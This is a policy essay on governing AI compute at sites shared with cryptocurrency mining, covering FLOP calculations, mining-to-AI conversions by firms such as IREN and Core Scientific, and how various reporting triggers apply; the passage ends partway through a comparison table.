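# Governing AI compute when chips and sites are shared with crypto mining

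## What compute rules measure, and what mining has to do with it

Compute governance is the attempt to regulate artificial intelligence through the computing power, or "compute", that it needs. Researchers have proposed rules, some of which governments have enacted, that depend on who holds the specialised chips, how much computation those chips perform, and whether it trains an AI model. Cryptocurrency mining complicates these rules because it also uses electricity and chips on an industrial scale, it can run on some of the chips that AI uses, and many mining companies are turning their sites into AI data centres.

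Suppose an inspector visits a building that draws 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 American homes. The operator says that part of the building mines cryptocurrency and that AI companies rent the rest. The inspector wants to know whether anyone there is training a large AI model, but cannot tell from the electricity meter or a satellite picture of the roof. Even a complete list of the chips may not be enough, depending on which chips they are.

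### Compute, training and inference

The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. Two quantities go by nearly the same name. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a speed, and belongs to a chip or a building. A plain total of FLOP is an amount of work, and belongs to a job. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the conversion for one Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s: a week of running comes to 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. For a whole job,

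total FLOP = number of chips × top speed of each × share of that speed actually reached × time.

The same calculation works for the inspector's building. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, puts the power draw of 16 of Nvidia's later H100 chips at about 26 kilowatts, including their servers and cooling. At that rate, 100 megawatts would power about 60,000 H100s. If they ran at 30% of their top speed, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) assume for a cost estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, they would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. A US executive order, since revoked, told developers to report training runs of that size. If the building held only Bitcoin machines, it would draw the same 100 megawatts but do no AI computation.

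A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with instructions for combining them. To set the weights during training, the computer runs data through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works backwards to find how each weight contributed to the error, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this a great many times. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions, without changing the weights.

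Training a model uses far more compute than producing one answer with it, but a model produces many answers. Sastry and colleagues conclude that most AI compute goes to inference. They cite company estimates ranging from 60% at Google to 90% at Amazon's cloud business, though these date from around 2021 and the share may have changed since. The rules mostly count training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats compute thresholds as a useful pre-screen at the training stage that leaves everything afterward ungoverned.

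So the inspector often has to distinguish training from inference as well as from mining. Even where no mining is involved, training and inference routinely share chips. According to *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025), operators sometimes move TPUs, Google's AI chips, from training to inference when the chips would otherwise be idle or when demand peaks.

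### What mining does

Bitcoin has no central bookkeeper, so computers compete to add the next batch of transactions to a shared ledger, and the winner collects newly issued coins. This competition is called proof of work. A miner attaches an arbitrary number to the batch and puts the result through a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any input into a random-looking number. If the output falls below a target, the miner wins. Otherwise, the miner changes the arbitrary number and tries again.

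Nobody knows a way to win that is substantially better than guessing. Bitcoin's hash is 256 bits long, so if the target is T, each guess has about a T/2²⁵⁶ chance of winning, and a win takes about 2²⁵⁶/T guesses on average. The number of guesses per second is the hashrate. When miners add machines, the network lowers the target, which makes winning harder, and when miners leave, it raises the target. This keeps new batches coming about every ten minutes, so adding machines doesn't make the ledger faster.

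Mining does not resemble learning, because a failed attempt does nothing to improve the next one. Mining machines also exchange almost no data, whereas the chips in a large training run work on one job together and have to keep merging their results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this as a cycle of about one second, with a burst of calculation followed by a lull while the chips communicate.

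Mining runs on two kinds of hardware, and treating them as the same causes a lot of confusion. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a programmable chip that performs many calculations in parallel. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes the data-centre versions as combining special units for AI arithmetic with thousands of parallel lanes and very fast memory. Because GPUs are programmable, they can also run the hashing programs used in mining.

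A mining ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) has one hash function built into its circuitry. It computes that function with far less electricity than a GPU would need, but it cannot do anything else, such as load a model or multiply two matrices. A hall of Bitcoin ASICs therefore has an enormous hashrate but virtually no FLOP capacity, and converting its hashrate into FLOP would not help a regulator assess its capacity for AI.

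GPU mining peaked with Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that stopped using proof of work in 2022. Nvidia even sold GPUs without display outputs for mining. According to *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025), hundreds of thousands of these cards ended up as scrap or on the second-hand market after the change.

### Why regulators reach for compute, and what it misses

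Sastry and colleagues still make the fullest case for governing AI through compute. AI also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, but data and algorithms cost almost nothing to copy, and skill is hard to measure. Chips are physical objects, and training a leading model takes thousands of them and a large power supply, which outsiders can detect. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and a government can block its sale. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speeds. Very few companies design or make them. When the paper appeared, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips.

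Detection is perhaps the best-established part of this. Parshall calculates that performing 10²⁷ FLOP in secret within two years would take roughly 20,000 H100s, drawing 32 megawatts around the clock. Satellites can readily detect facilities above about 10 megawatts. A run split across hundreds of small sites would be harder to detect, and the study focuses mainly on that case.

An overseer has to find a building and also check how its chips are used. Parshall describes these two tasks with terms from arms control. Completeness means that the overseer has accounted for every chip that could train a model, and correctness means that the declared chips are doing what their owner declared. The study addresses only completeness. Its list of industrial sites that could hide a large AI cluster leaves out data centres and crypto mines because it assumes that a treaty would already have them on record.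 The 100-megawatt building is already on record, so the remaining problem is correctness.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that locating a data centre does not identify the models inside, and that someone would still have to separate the AI work from the other work that most data centres host. Yet one of their safeguards depends on that separation. To protect privacy and ordinary business, they want the rules to exclude small-scale and non-AI computing, and they think light inspection can tell frontier AI from the rest fairly easily. That seems right for a hall of ASICs but is much less clear for a hall of GPUs, because an exemption for mining gives anyone secretly training a model a reason to call it mining.

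Even with perfect readings, compute rules would have a second weakness, because compute is an input and regulators care about what the model can do. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds but call training compute an "imperfect proxy for risk", suitable as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Better algorithms keep lowering the FLOP needed for a given ability. Narrow models can also be very capable on little compute. For example, AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed fewer than 10²³ FLOP. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that training compute does not reflect how widely people use a model, and advises against relying on it alone. Some researchers would drop compute thresholds entirely, and *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds a "clear lack of consensus" in the literature.

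Figures from December 2026 have intensified the dispute. Our World in Data's highest training estimate for any notable model is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but it has no figure for about half of the notable models, including many of the newest leading ones. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that in the same week Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. On LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. A reply pointed out that the disclosure covered only "most" of the models, so the largest may have used more.

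The reply is fair, but it doesn't remove the worry. *The Closing Window* (2026) names two conditions for a training threshold to work: advanced models must need large, monitored clusters, and the models that people can train below the threshold must not be dangerous. Anthropic's disclosure gives some reason to doubt the second condition. Mixed sites, where AI and mining share a facility, make the monitoring required by the first condition harder. A FLOP count is still useful as a ceiling, since a building that performed only 10²² FLOP all year did not train a leading general-purpose model. But the overseer can't establish that ceiling without knowing which machines were calculating.

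### Three ways for AI and mining to share

"Sharing compute" can refer to any of three arrangements between AI and mining, and each causes a different kind of measurement to fail.

AI computing and crypto mining most often share only a building and a power line. A Bitcoin miner with land, a grid connection and cooling fills one hall with GPUs for AI customers and keeps its ASICs running in another. This arrangement is the easiest to inspect because GPUs and ASICs are different machines, and an inspector can walk the halls and count each kind. The main remaining difficulty is working out how much power each uses. A meter at the gate records only the combined load, so the overseer needs separate meters, or at least a trustworthy list of the equipment behind the single meter. That list goes out of date as the operator swaps ASICs for GPUs.

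Less often, the same GPUs switch between AI and mining. They might train a model for a tenant in March, mine in April while nobody rents them, and serve a chatbot in May. This seems uncommon at present because Ethereum, the main coin that GPUs mined, no longer uses mining, and AI customers will generally pay more for a good GPU than mining earns. A large enough rise in the price of another coin could reverse that without any new construction. When GPUs switch, even a perfect inventory of chips gives only an upper limit on how much AI training they did. The 60,000 H100s could have performed 10²⁶ FLOP of training in two months, or none, so the overseer also needs a record of hours by type of job. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a ledger of this sort for AI companies, listing the GPU-hours and purpose of every workload. Their proposal does not address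 mining, but a site that switches would need a similar record.

In the rarest case, a single computation does both mining and AI work. Cryptographers have designed proof-of-work schemes around matrix multiplication, the main arithmetic of AI, and a network called Pearl uses one. In principle, the multiplications that run a model can also serve as attempts to earn coins. An overseer then can't divide a chip's hours between mining and AI, because the same hour counts as both. The overseer has to determine where the matrices came from and whether the computation changed any model's weights.

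A rule that treats all three arrangements alike will cover too much or too little. Covering mining sites based on their power draw would burden ASIC halls that can't train models, while exempting any computation that earns coins may let through one that is also training a model.

### What an overseer has to do

For the 100-megawatt building the work comes down to five steps.

1. Find out which chips are on the site, and which of them could change jobs.
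2. Decide what triggers a legal duty: owning the hardware, using a certain amount of compute, or training a model of a certain size. Places that already regulate mining offer some experience here.
3. Count the compute that each tenant used, whatever it was for.
4. Identify the workload as training, inference or mining, preferably without reading anyone's code or data.
5. Make sure that the readings are genuine and that the chips are where the records put them.

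Steps 3 and 4 are separate because the evidence for them differs. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that companies renting out compute can already measure how much a customer has used, and could probably develop ways to recognise a large training run from billing records and basic technical data. But *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists both classifying workloads and verifying them as unsolved problems. Power readings illustrate the difficulty. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates them as good enough for coarse detection today, but unable on their own to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation. Kimpson and colleagues do much better by looking for the rhythm of training, but they used simulated data, and other workloads with a similar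 rhythm can trigger their detector.

Heim and colleagues also rely on the compute provider to act as an intermediary between the regulator and the AI company, as banks do in enforcing money laundering rules. At a site shared with crypto mining, the provider may also be the miner, so it would be vouching for its own mining hall as well as its tenants' halls.

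## Finding out which chips and sites can switch

An inventory of the 100-megawatt building describes it only on the day of the inspection, so the inspector also needs to know how soon it could go out of date. That depends on what would have to change. An operator can switch a GPU to a different job in minutes, but refitting a hall takes most of a year or longer, and a Bitcoin ASIC cannot run an AI model at all.

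### How long each part takes to switch

An operator who wants AI revenue from a hall of mining ASICs has to replace the machines with other hardware. IREN, an Australian company that until recently earned most of its money from Bitcoin, wrote off $31.8 million of mining hardware in the last quarter of 2025, which the financial site Barchart attributes to its move from ASICs to GPUs. Core Scientific, a Texas company that hosts both mining and AI, wrote down $266.5 million of mining assets in early 2026. The company blamed weak Bitcoin prices and poor mining returns, according to *Core Scientific Exits Bitcoin Mining by End of 2026* (Chowdhary, 2026), so that figure doesn't measure conversion alone. Poor mining returns still lower the value of ASICs, though, because they have no second use to support their price.

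An operator can switch a GPU between mining and AI work by stopping one program and starting another. Miners lose almost nothing by stopping. AI companies lose a little more when they stop a training run, but they already save copies of the half-trained model, called checkpoints, in case of a fault. Mike Maniscalco, chief technology officer of the data-centre company Applied Digital, told the trade magazine DCD that a run could in theory shut down when power is scarce and resume from its last checkpoint, losing only a little training time. An operator could use the same method to train at night and mine by day. The main cost would be the lost income from whichever job was stopped.

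GPUs switch more easily from AI training to mining than the other way. A cluster equipped for training can start mining straight away, but GPUs installed only for mining may lack the fast network links that a large training run needs, and adding those links takes new hardware. So an inspector who finds GPUs should also look at the cabling between them. Expensive networking suggests that the owner bought the GPUs for AI, even if they are mining during the inspection.

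Buildings take much longer to convert. *Crypto mines are turning into AI factories* (Smolaks, 2025) describes mines with no batteries, generators or spare cooling equipment, some with machines outdoors under little more than a rain cover. This is reasonable for a miner, who loses only a few hours of coins in a power cut. AI hardware costs far more and produces much more heat per cabinet. At the time, Nvidia's latest AI systems drew 130 kilowatts or more per cabinet and needed liquid cooling piped directly to the chips. Adam Sullivan, Core Scientific's chief executive, told DCD that a conversion means adding chillers, batteries and generators, among other equipment.

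Giga Energy began building a 60-megawatt AI data centre in Texas in July 2026 and aims to finish in under eight months, less than half the time a traditional project takes (Bacudo, 2026, *Giga Energy signs USD $1 billion Texas data centre lease*). That implies a traditional project takes well over a year. Giga hasn't finished yet, and its schedule is only a rough guide to converting a crypto mine, which may save time on the power supply but lose some clearing out the old mining equipment.

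Conversion costs are hard to compare because prices quoted "per megawatt" may cover different things. Sullivan put a conventional data centre with full backup at $10–12 million per megawatt, and said that AI customers accept a simpler design costing a few million less. That suggests roughly $7–9 million per megawatt for the building, power and cooling equipment, excluding chips. Chips are a very large additional expense. In February 2026, IREN had $5.5 billion in loans and customer prepayments for its contract with Microsoft, enough to cover 95% of the cost of the GPUs (IREN 2026).

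The number of megawatts also changes during a conversion. Corey Needles, who runs the data-centre business of the former miner Northern Data, told DCD that a 55-megawatt crypto site would make an AI site of half that size at most, because the extra equipment takes up so much of the land. If the work costs $8 million per finished megawatt, converting the mine into 27.5 megawatts of AI capacity would cost $220 million, or $4 million per megawatt of the original mine. An executive could quote either rate for the same project. A low quote may also leave out the land, the substation and the shell of the building because the miner already owns them, while a high one may cover entirely new construction. An overseer who uses a budget to judge what an operator is building should first ask which megawatts the budget is based on and whether it includes the chips.

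A hall of ASICs is unlikely to become a large training cluster between two quarterly inspections, because chillers and generators are bulky and take months to install. A smaller AI hall could be ready sooner. In *Mullet Mining*, Philpot and San Miguel advise miners to start with air-cooled GPUs, spaced less densely, and add liquid cooling when demand grows. If a hall already contains GPUs, quarterly inspections would reveal very little about how the operator used them between visits.

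Miners can reuse almost all of a site's grid connection, and for many it is the main thing they have to sell. *Meet 'Captain Keel,' the 37-year-old steering a Bitcoin miner* (Tully, 2026) reports that Ben Gagnon, who now runs the former Bitcoin miner Bitfarms, decided in late 2023 that its power supply was worth more than its machines. The company, since renamed Keel Infrastructure, can also consolidate some of its power. The Energy Mag's *Keel Falls 10% as Revenue Halves* reports an agreement with a Québec utility to transfer 96 megawatts of capacity for a single data-centre campus.

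A mining site's power connection may not be reliable enough for AI. Miners can cut their power use to almost nothing within minutes when electricity is expensive, and some choose sites and contracts with that in mind. AI customers usually have contracts that guarantee uptime, so they may not accept the same connection without backup batteries or generators.

The location of a converted mining site also gives a weak hint about its workload. Miners went wherever power was cheap, often far from cities. Philpot and San Miguel think such places suit training, whereas inference for users who expect quick answers needs good fibre links and a site within about 100 miles of a major city. A remote former mine full of GPUs is therefore somewhat more likely to be training models than serving a chatbot, though it could be running inference for customers who don't mind a delay.

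### From Ethereum to AI

CoreWeave, now a large AI cloud company, is the best-known company to move from crypto mining to AI, and it did so with GPUs. It started mining in 2016 and shifted to AI in 2019, according to *CoreWeave's $9 billion acquisition of Core Scientific provides an AI road map* (Weiss, 2025). But Sullivan, speaking to DCD, recalled that Core Scientific hosted CoreWeave as an Ethereum miner from 2019 to 2022, so the two businesses seem to have overlapped for about three years. An inspector visiting during that time would have found one company with uses for GPUs in both mining and AI.

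Ethereum ended mining on its network in September 2022 by replacing proof of work with proof of stake, in which holders lock up coins as a deposit instead of competing to perform computations. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later, and AI companies soon replaced miners as the source of demand for GPUs.

In March 2024 the two companies announced a new deal for Core Scientific to refit a mining facility in Austin and rent it to CoreWeave for AI. Tully describes this as the moment Gagnon saw who the right customer for a miner's power was. CoreWeave later took space at other sites, including some where it had once kept its mining GPUs.

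In July 2025 CoreWeave announced that it would buy Core Scientific for about $9 billion and expected to complete the purchase by the end of the year, but it did not. In November 2026 Core Scientific was still reporting its own results, with CoreWeave as a tenant. The purchase would have given one company the records of both the buildings and the computing. Because the companies are still separate, Core Scientific knows how much power each hall uses and CoreWeave knows what its GPUs are doing, so an overseer may have to get information from both.

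### Where the conversions stood in late 2026

Among the companies whose figures are easy to check, Core Scientific has moved furthest from mining to AI. In the third quarter of 2025, it reported revenue of $81.1 million, about four-fifths of it from mining for itself or hosting customers' mining machines. Chowdhary puts its revenue a year later at $232.9 million, with 92% from renting space and power to AI tenants. It was charging rent on 485 megawatts, all of it rented by CoreWeave. That much power would supply roughly 300,000 H100s at the rate used earlier for the inspector's building. A further 530 megawatts, under an agreement backed by the chip company AMD, should start becoming available in 2027.

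Core Scientific had unplugged about half of its mining machines since January and said that it would stop mining by the end of the year. Its executives gave this date on a call with investors, but in its written results, the company said only that it would convert the remaining mines as circumstances allow (Ehsan, 2026, *Core Scientific Is Quitting Bitcoin Mining*). An overseer should read the date as an intention and keep treating those sites as mixed until the last ASICs are gone.

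IREN changed even faster. In the last quarter of 2025 it earned $167.4 million from Bitcoin and $17.3 million from AI. Telecompaper's *Iren AI Cloud revenue nearly triples to USD 200 mln* reports that by the third quarter of 2026 it earned $28 million from Bitcoin and $200 million from AI. A regulator who had classified IREN as a miner based on its income at the start of the year would have been badly wrong by the autumn. IREN aims to have mostly stopped mining by 31 December 2026, but its AI targets have slipped. EconoTimes' *Three Brokerages Lower IREN Price Targets After AI Cloud Revenue Jump* (2026) reports that it now expects to reach revenue of $4 billion a year only in 2027.

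Keel Infrastructure shows how long a site can spend between the two uses. In its May 2026 results, the company called its change of name the completion of a "nearly two-year strategic transformation" (Keel Infrastructure, 2026). By August it had shut down all its US mines (The Block, *Keel shutters all US bitcoin mining operations amid continuing AI pivot*, 2026). Yet at the end of September it had no AI capacity earning revenue, according to Sean's analysis of its filings (*What Does Keel Infrastructure Do?*, 2026). As of November it had no signed lease either, although it had earlier been confident of signing leases at three sites by the end of the year (Quartr, *Keel Infrastructure (KEEL) Q1 2026 earnings summary*). It was building 18 megawatts in Washington State and still mining in Québec.

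Keel's power figures need the same care. The company advertises a pipeline of about 2,200 megawatts, but Sean's breakdown shows that only 218 megawatts had reached its sites. Utilities had promised another 438, and the remaining 1,521 were still under study. An overseer planning inspections for the coming year would want to count the 218 megawatts, and perhaps part of the 438.

Other large miners have moved more slowly. MARA mined 24.4 bitcoin a day in the third quarter of 2026, slightly more than a year before, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *MARA Holdings Q3 2026* (2026) notes that two data-centre leases the company was counting on may slip into 2027. On 1 December Hut 8 (2026) announced an 18-year lease worth $7.2 billion, or about $400 million a year, with "a developer of frontier AI models", the kind of tenant that rules based on training compute are aimed at. Investors are also buying into miners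 to convert them. *Cracks in the crypto world?* (Amir, 2026) reports that the data-centre developer AiOnX paid $500 million in June for a large stake in the Bitcoin miner Genesis Digital Assets, which it plans to convert.

Philpot and San Miguel put the AI contracts that miners have announced at more than $65 billion. They work in marketing and sales at Luxor Technology and invite readers to book a consultation on converting their sites, so they stand to benefit from the trend. A larger problem is that the total adds up promises lasting a decade or more, many for buildings that don't exist yet. The megawatts that tenants already pay rent on are a much better measure of where AI computing is happening. Companies with listed shares often publish this figure, but private operators have less reason to.

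### Sites that keep both

Some operators plan to keep mining beside their AI halls. Philpot and San Miguel recommend giving AI first claim on the power and letting mining use the rest. AI customers seldom fill a new site at once, and the operator may have to pay for the full power supply in the meantime. ASICs earn some money from the surplus power, and the operator turns them off as GPUs arrive.

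Suppose the 100-megawatt building starts the year using 20 megawatts for AI and 80 for mining, and ends it using 80 for AI and 20 for mining. Its electricity meter reads about 100 megawatts all year, even though its capacity for AI training has quadrupled.

Commercial pressure may lead operators to keep records that would serve a regulator better. Philpot and San Miguel say that mixed sites fail most often because the operator never settled which machines to turn off and when. They advise putting the boundary between mining and AI in writing before installing any GPUs, since an AI customer will leave if mining interferes with its power or cooling. A regulator could ask for that document and for readings from the separate meters an operator would need to enforce it. Operators would already be keeping these records for their own purposes, so the request would add little work. But the records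 would cover only power, so the regulator couldn't tell from them whether the GPUs on the AI side were training models.

A company's public description of itself is a poor substitute for records like these. Smolaks found that Applied Digital removed every mention of cryptocurrency from its website in 2024 while it still had more than 100 megawatts of mining. The company was about to announce a 250-megawatt AI campus in North Dakota, with CoreWeave as the tenant. An overseer relying on the website would have missed the mining, and could similarly miss AI work at a company that wanted to look like a miner.

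It isn't clear how long mixed sites will remain common. Core Scientific and IREN both started with large mining fleets and chose to leave mining altogether, which suggests that big operators run mixed sites mainly while converting from mining to AI. Smaller sites with cheap but unreliable power have more reason to keep their ASICs.

### When a claim to be mining is hard to believe

Suppose the inspector finds a hall of new data-centre GPUs and the operator says that they are mining. The prices of 2026 give a reason to doubt it. IREN's February target was to earn $3.4 billion a year from 140,000 GPUs, so

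$3.4 billion ÷ 140,000 GPUs ÷ 365 days ≈ $67 per GPU per day,

or a little under $3 an hour. This is a target for revenue, out of which IREN has to pay for the chips, the electricity and everything else.

Bitcoin mining would earn much less than GPU rental from the same electricity. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling uses about 1.6 kilowatts. An efficient recent ASIC needs about 17.5 kilowatts to make one petahash (10¹⁵ guesses) per second. Philpot and San Miguel give the record-low earnings for that rate as $27–28, a figure miners conventionally quote per day. At that price, 1.6 kilowatts of mining brings in about $2.60 a day, roughly a twenty-fifth of what the GPU would earn from rent. IREN's newer GPUs draw more power than an H100, but even at twice the power, the rent would be more than ten times the mining income.

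The GPU itself would do far worse at Bitcoin. Even at a generous 100 billion guesses a second, it would earn less than a third of a cent a day. An operator mining with GPUs would choose a coin whose hash function suits them. Returns on those coins vary but are likely to stay low, because anyone with an old gaming card can start mining. The network makes mining harder as more people join, so earnings tend to fall towards the cost of electricity. An H100 uses about 39 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs $2.34 at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. A few dollars a day is therefore a reasonable guess for its earnings, though it is based on this reasoning rather than a measured price. Pearl's matrix-multiplication mining is different because its coins can come on top of income from AI.

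If the building's 60,000 GPUs mined for two months at $3 a day each, they would bring in about $11 million. Renting them out at IREN's rate would bring in about $240 million. Those GPUs would also need about two months for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. An operator who says the GPUs spent that time mining is claiming to have given up nearly $230 million, and should be able to explain why.

A mining loss is suspicious when somebody else would pay well to use the hardware, especially if the operator has also bought liquid cooling and fast networking that mining doesn't need. A loss alone is not suspicious. In the third quarter of 2026, Core Scientific's own mining made a gross loss of $7.5 million on revenue of $12.3 million, with costs of about $1.60 for every dollar of bitcoin, but it was running ASICs in a business it was closing down. Even a suspicious loss is only a reason for the inspector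 to look more closely, not proof of training, because the GPUs may be running inference for a customer the operator would rather not name.

The most common honest reason for mining with expensive GPUs is probably that nobody wants to rent them. The owner has already paid for the chips, so mining is worthwhile whenever it earns more than the electricity costs, which is about $2 a day. Older GPUs reach this point sooner because they rent for less. Sullivan told DCD that he worried about companies building data centres for delivery around 2028 without a customer. If he is right, many GPUs could be idle by then, and claims to be mining with them would be much more believable. An overseer could ask whether the operator had advertised the capacity, and at what price. A complete cluster mining for two months needs more explanation than a few hundred GPUs mining over a slow weekend.

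A jump in a coin's price could also make the claim true. Mining income would have to rise more than twentyfold from the guess above to exceed the $67 a day a tenant pays, but a much smaller rise would make mining worthwhile on idle GPUs. The higher income probably wouldn't last, because GPUs can join the network within minutes and the difficulty then rises. Coin prices and mining difficulty are public, so an overseer can check whether mining was unusually profitable on the dates the operator gives.

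The comparison with rent is no use when an operator isn't trying to make money or can't rent the GPUs out. A government might want coins that it can spend abroad, and a company that bought its chips in breach of export controls might not dare to advertise them. Someone secretly training a model could also keep the GPUs off the rental market and plausibly describe them as idle capacity. Checking the economics will catch a careless operator more easily than one who has planned the deception, and careful operators are more likely to be able to afford the training run.

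## Choosing what triggers a duty to report or obtain a licence

An operator who can't explain why valuable GPUs are mining may or may not have broken a rule, depending on what triggers the rule. A legislature can attach a duty to a training run, to a cluster of chips large enough to carry one out, to the customer who rents the chips, to the export of the chips, or to the site's power supply. When an operator switches such a cluster from mining to training, a duty based on training runs may begin. A duty based on the cluster's capacity would already have applied, and duties based on the customer, exports or power supply may not change.

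A reporting rule can cover more sites than it needs to, because an innocent company only has to do some extra paperwork. A licensing rule that covered miners and animation studios would do real damage, because their work would have to wait until an official approved it.

### Training runs

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but some American states have kept the 10²⁶ threshold.

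California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same wording to define a frontier model. The compute count includes pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the later stages that refine the model (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Most of the duties apply only if the developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. A developer that crosses only the compute threshold publishes a simpler report, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

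New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and a compute cost above $100 million. That version also covered distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) if it cost more than $5 million. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a frontier AI law.

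The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission and can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. These duties have applied since August 2025. Ansari notes that the Commission may change the threshold, but that the Act has no formula for doing so.

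A rule based on the total compute used in a training run suits honest miners, because mining doesn't count toward the total. Switching between mining and training doesn't reset it. If the operator of the 100-megawatt building trained a model at night and mined by day, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about four months instead of two, but the developer would have the same duty.

But the rule works only if somebody knows that the training happened. Ansari finds that the EU, US and UK have all relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. The site's operator may have no duty to report the training. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act place obligations only on developers, whereas an earlier California bill, SB 1047, also covered compute providers. That bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required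 a provider to assess whether a large customer meant to train a covered model.

A lower threshold also leaves less time to notice a training run before it crosses the threshold. The 60,000 H100s that take two months to reach California's threshold would reach Europe's in about six days, and the operator could then mine cryptocurrency for the rest of the quarter.

### Clusters

Executive Order 14110 had a second trigger, which applied whether or not anyone was training a model. Owners had to report any cluster in a single data centre that had a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and a "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second "for training AI".

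Without the words "for training AI", the order's reporting threshold would not have distinguished a large Bitcoin mine from a giant AI cluster. Hashing consists of integer operations, and each Bitcoin guess takes a few thousand of them. At the efficiency of a recent ASIC, a 100-megawatt mine makes about 6 × 10¹⁸ guesses per second, so it performs more than 10²² integer operations per second, over a hundred times the threshold.

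The networking condition also excluded most GPU mines. If the owner of a large mine added fast links to train models, the duty to report would begin when the links were installed, which is a good time for a regulator to find out because training would not have started. The exact speed threshold was debatable, and in September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed raising it to 300 gigabits per second.

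The order didn't specify which number format to use when measuring capacity. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so the building's 60,000 H100s have a capacity of 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in the 16-bit format and 1.2 × 10²⁰ in the 8-bit format. The choice matters more for newer chips. Vladimir Nesov notes in a LessWrong reply to backslashN that Nvidia's Rubin chips run 4.4 times faster in the 8-bit format than in the 16-bit one.

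The owner of any cluster above the threshold must report it, even if the cluster mines coins, renders films or models the climate. At 10²⁰ this burden was very small. El Capitan, one of the largest supercomputers built for science and weapons research, has roughly 44,000 accelerator chips and would fall below the threshold on either count. A much lower threshold would cover university departments and animation studios, and for them a simple declaration would be far easier to justify than a licence.

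### Customers, chip exports and power

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. The rule has remained a proposal. Companies would have to identify foreign customers when they opened an account, so the duty would also cover those who rent GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. If a customer switched from mining to training AI models, only the duty to report could be affected.

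The definition of a cloud service covers services on which a customer can run software "that is not predefined", which leaves gaps at a mixed site. A company that sells shares of its hashrate would probably fall outside the rule because it chooses the software itself. A landlord like Core Scientific probably would too, because its tenants own the machines. An owner who stops mining and trains a model on its own GPUs has no customer to identify.

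Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers of rented GPUs to add up each customer's chip-hours and flag accounts as they approach a regulatory threshold. The provider wouldn't need to read the customer's code or data. A miner renting thousands of GPUs would also be flagged, but the provider could then ask what the GPUs were being used for. A customer could avoid being flagged by splitting the job among several providers (structuring).

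The American export rules for advanced chips, which date from October 2022, apply much earlier. Since 2023 they have used a score called total processing performance:

score = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × number of bits in each operation.

The main threshold in US export controls on chips is a total processing performance score of 4,800. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, while a Bitcoin ASIC scores zero. The threshold also covers Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that can mine some coins.

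This score separates ASICs from GPUs better than any of the other triggers, but the rule applies only when a chip crosses a border or changes hands. A buyer who mines for a year and then starts training incurs no new duty. Ansari argues that the controls depend on checking how buyers use the chips after the sale, detecting resale through third countries, and preventing restricted buyers from renting equivalent chips. The controls provide no way to do any of this. Chip registries are one attempt to provide it.

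Power is the easiest trigger to measure. To track energy use, the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires yearly reports from data centres whose computing equipment has a power demand "of at least 500kW", enough for about 300 H100s with their cooling. As a trigger for AI duties, the same threshold would cover nearly every commercial mine, and a change of workload would not affect whether a site was covered. A fixed power threshold also allows more computing with each generation of chips. Based on peak speed and rated power, an H100 performs about 1.8 times as many operations per watt as an A100.

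The five triggers give very different results when applied to the same 100-megawatt building. The table assumes that the GPUs have fast networking, regulators count 8-bit operations, the chips came from abroad, and a foreign customer rents the GPUs from a cloud company.

| Trigger | Bitcoin ASICs | GPUs mining | GPUs running inference | GPUs training for over two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run above 10²⁶ operations | No | No | No | Yes |
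| Cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign cloud customer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a possible further report |
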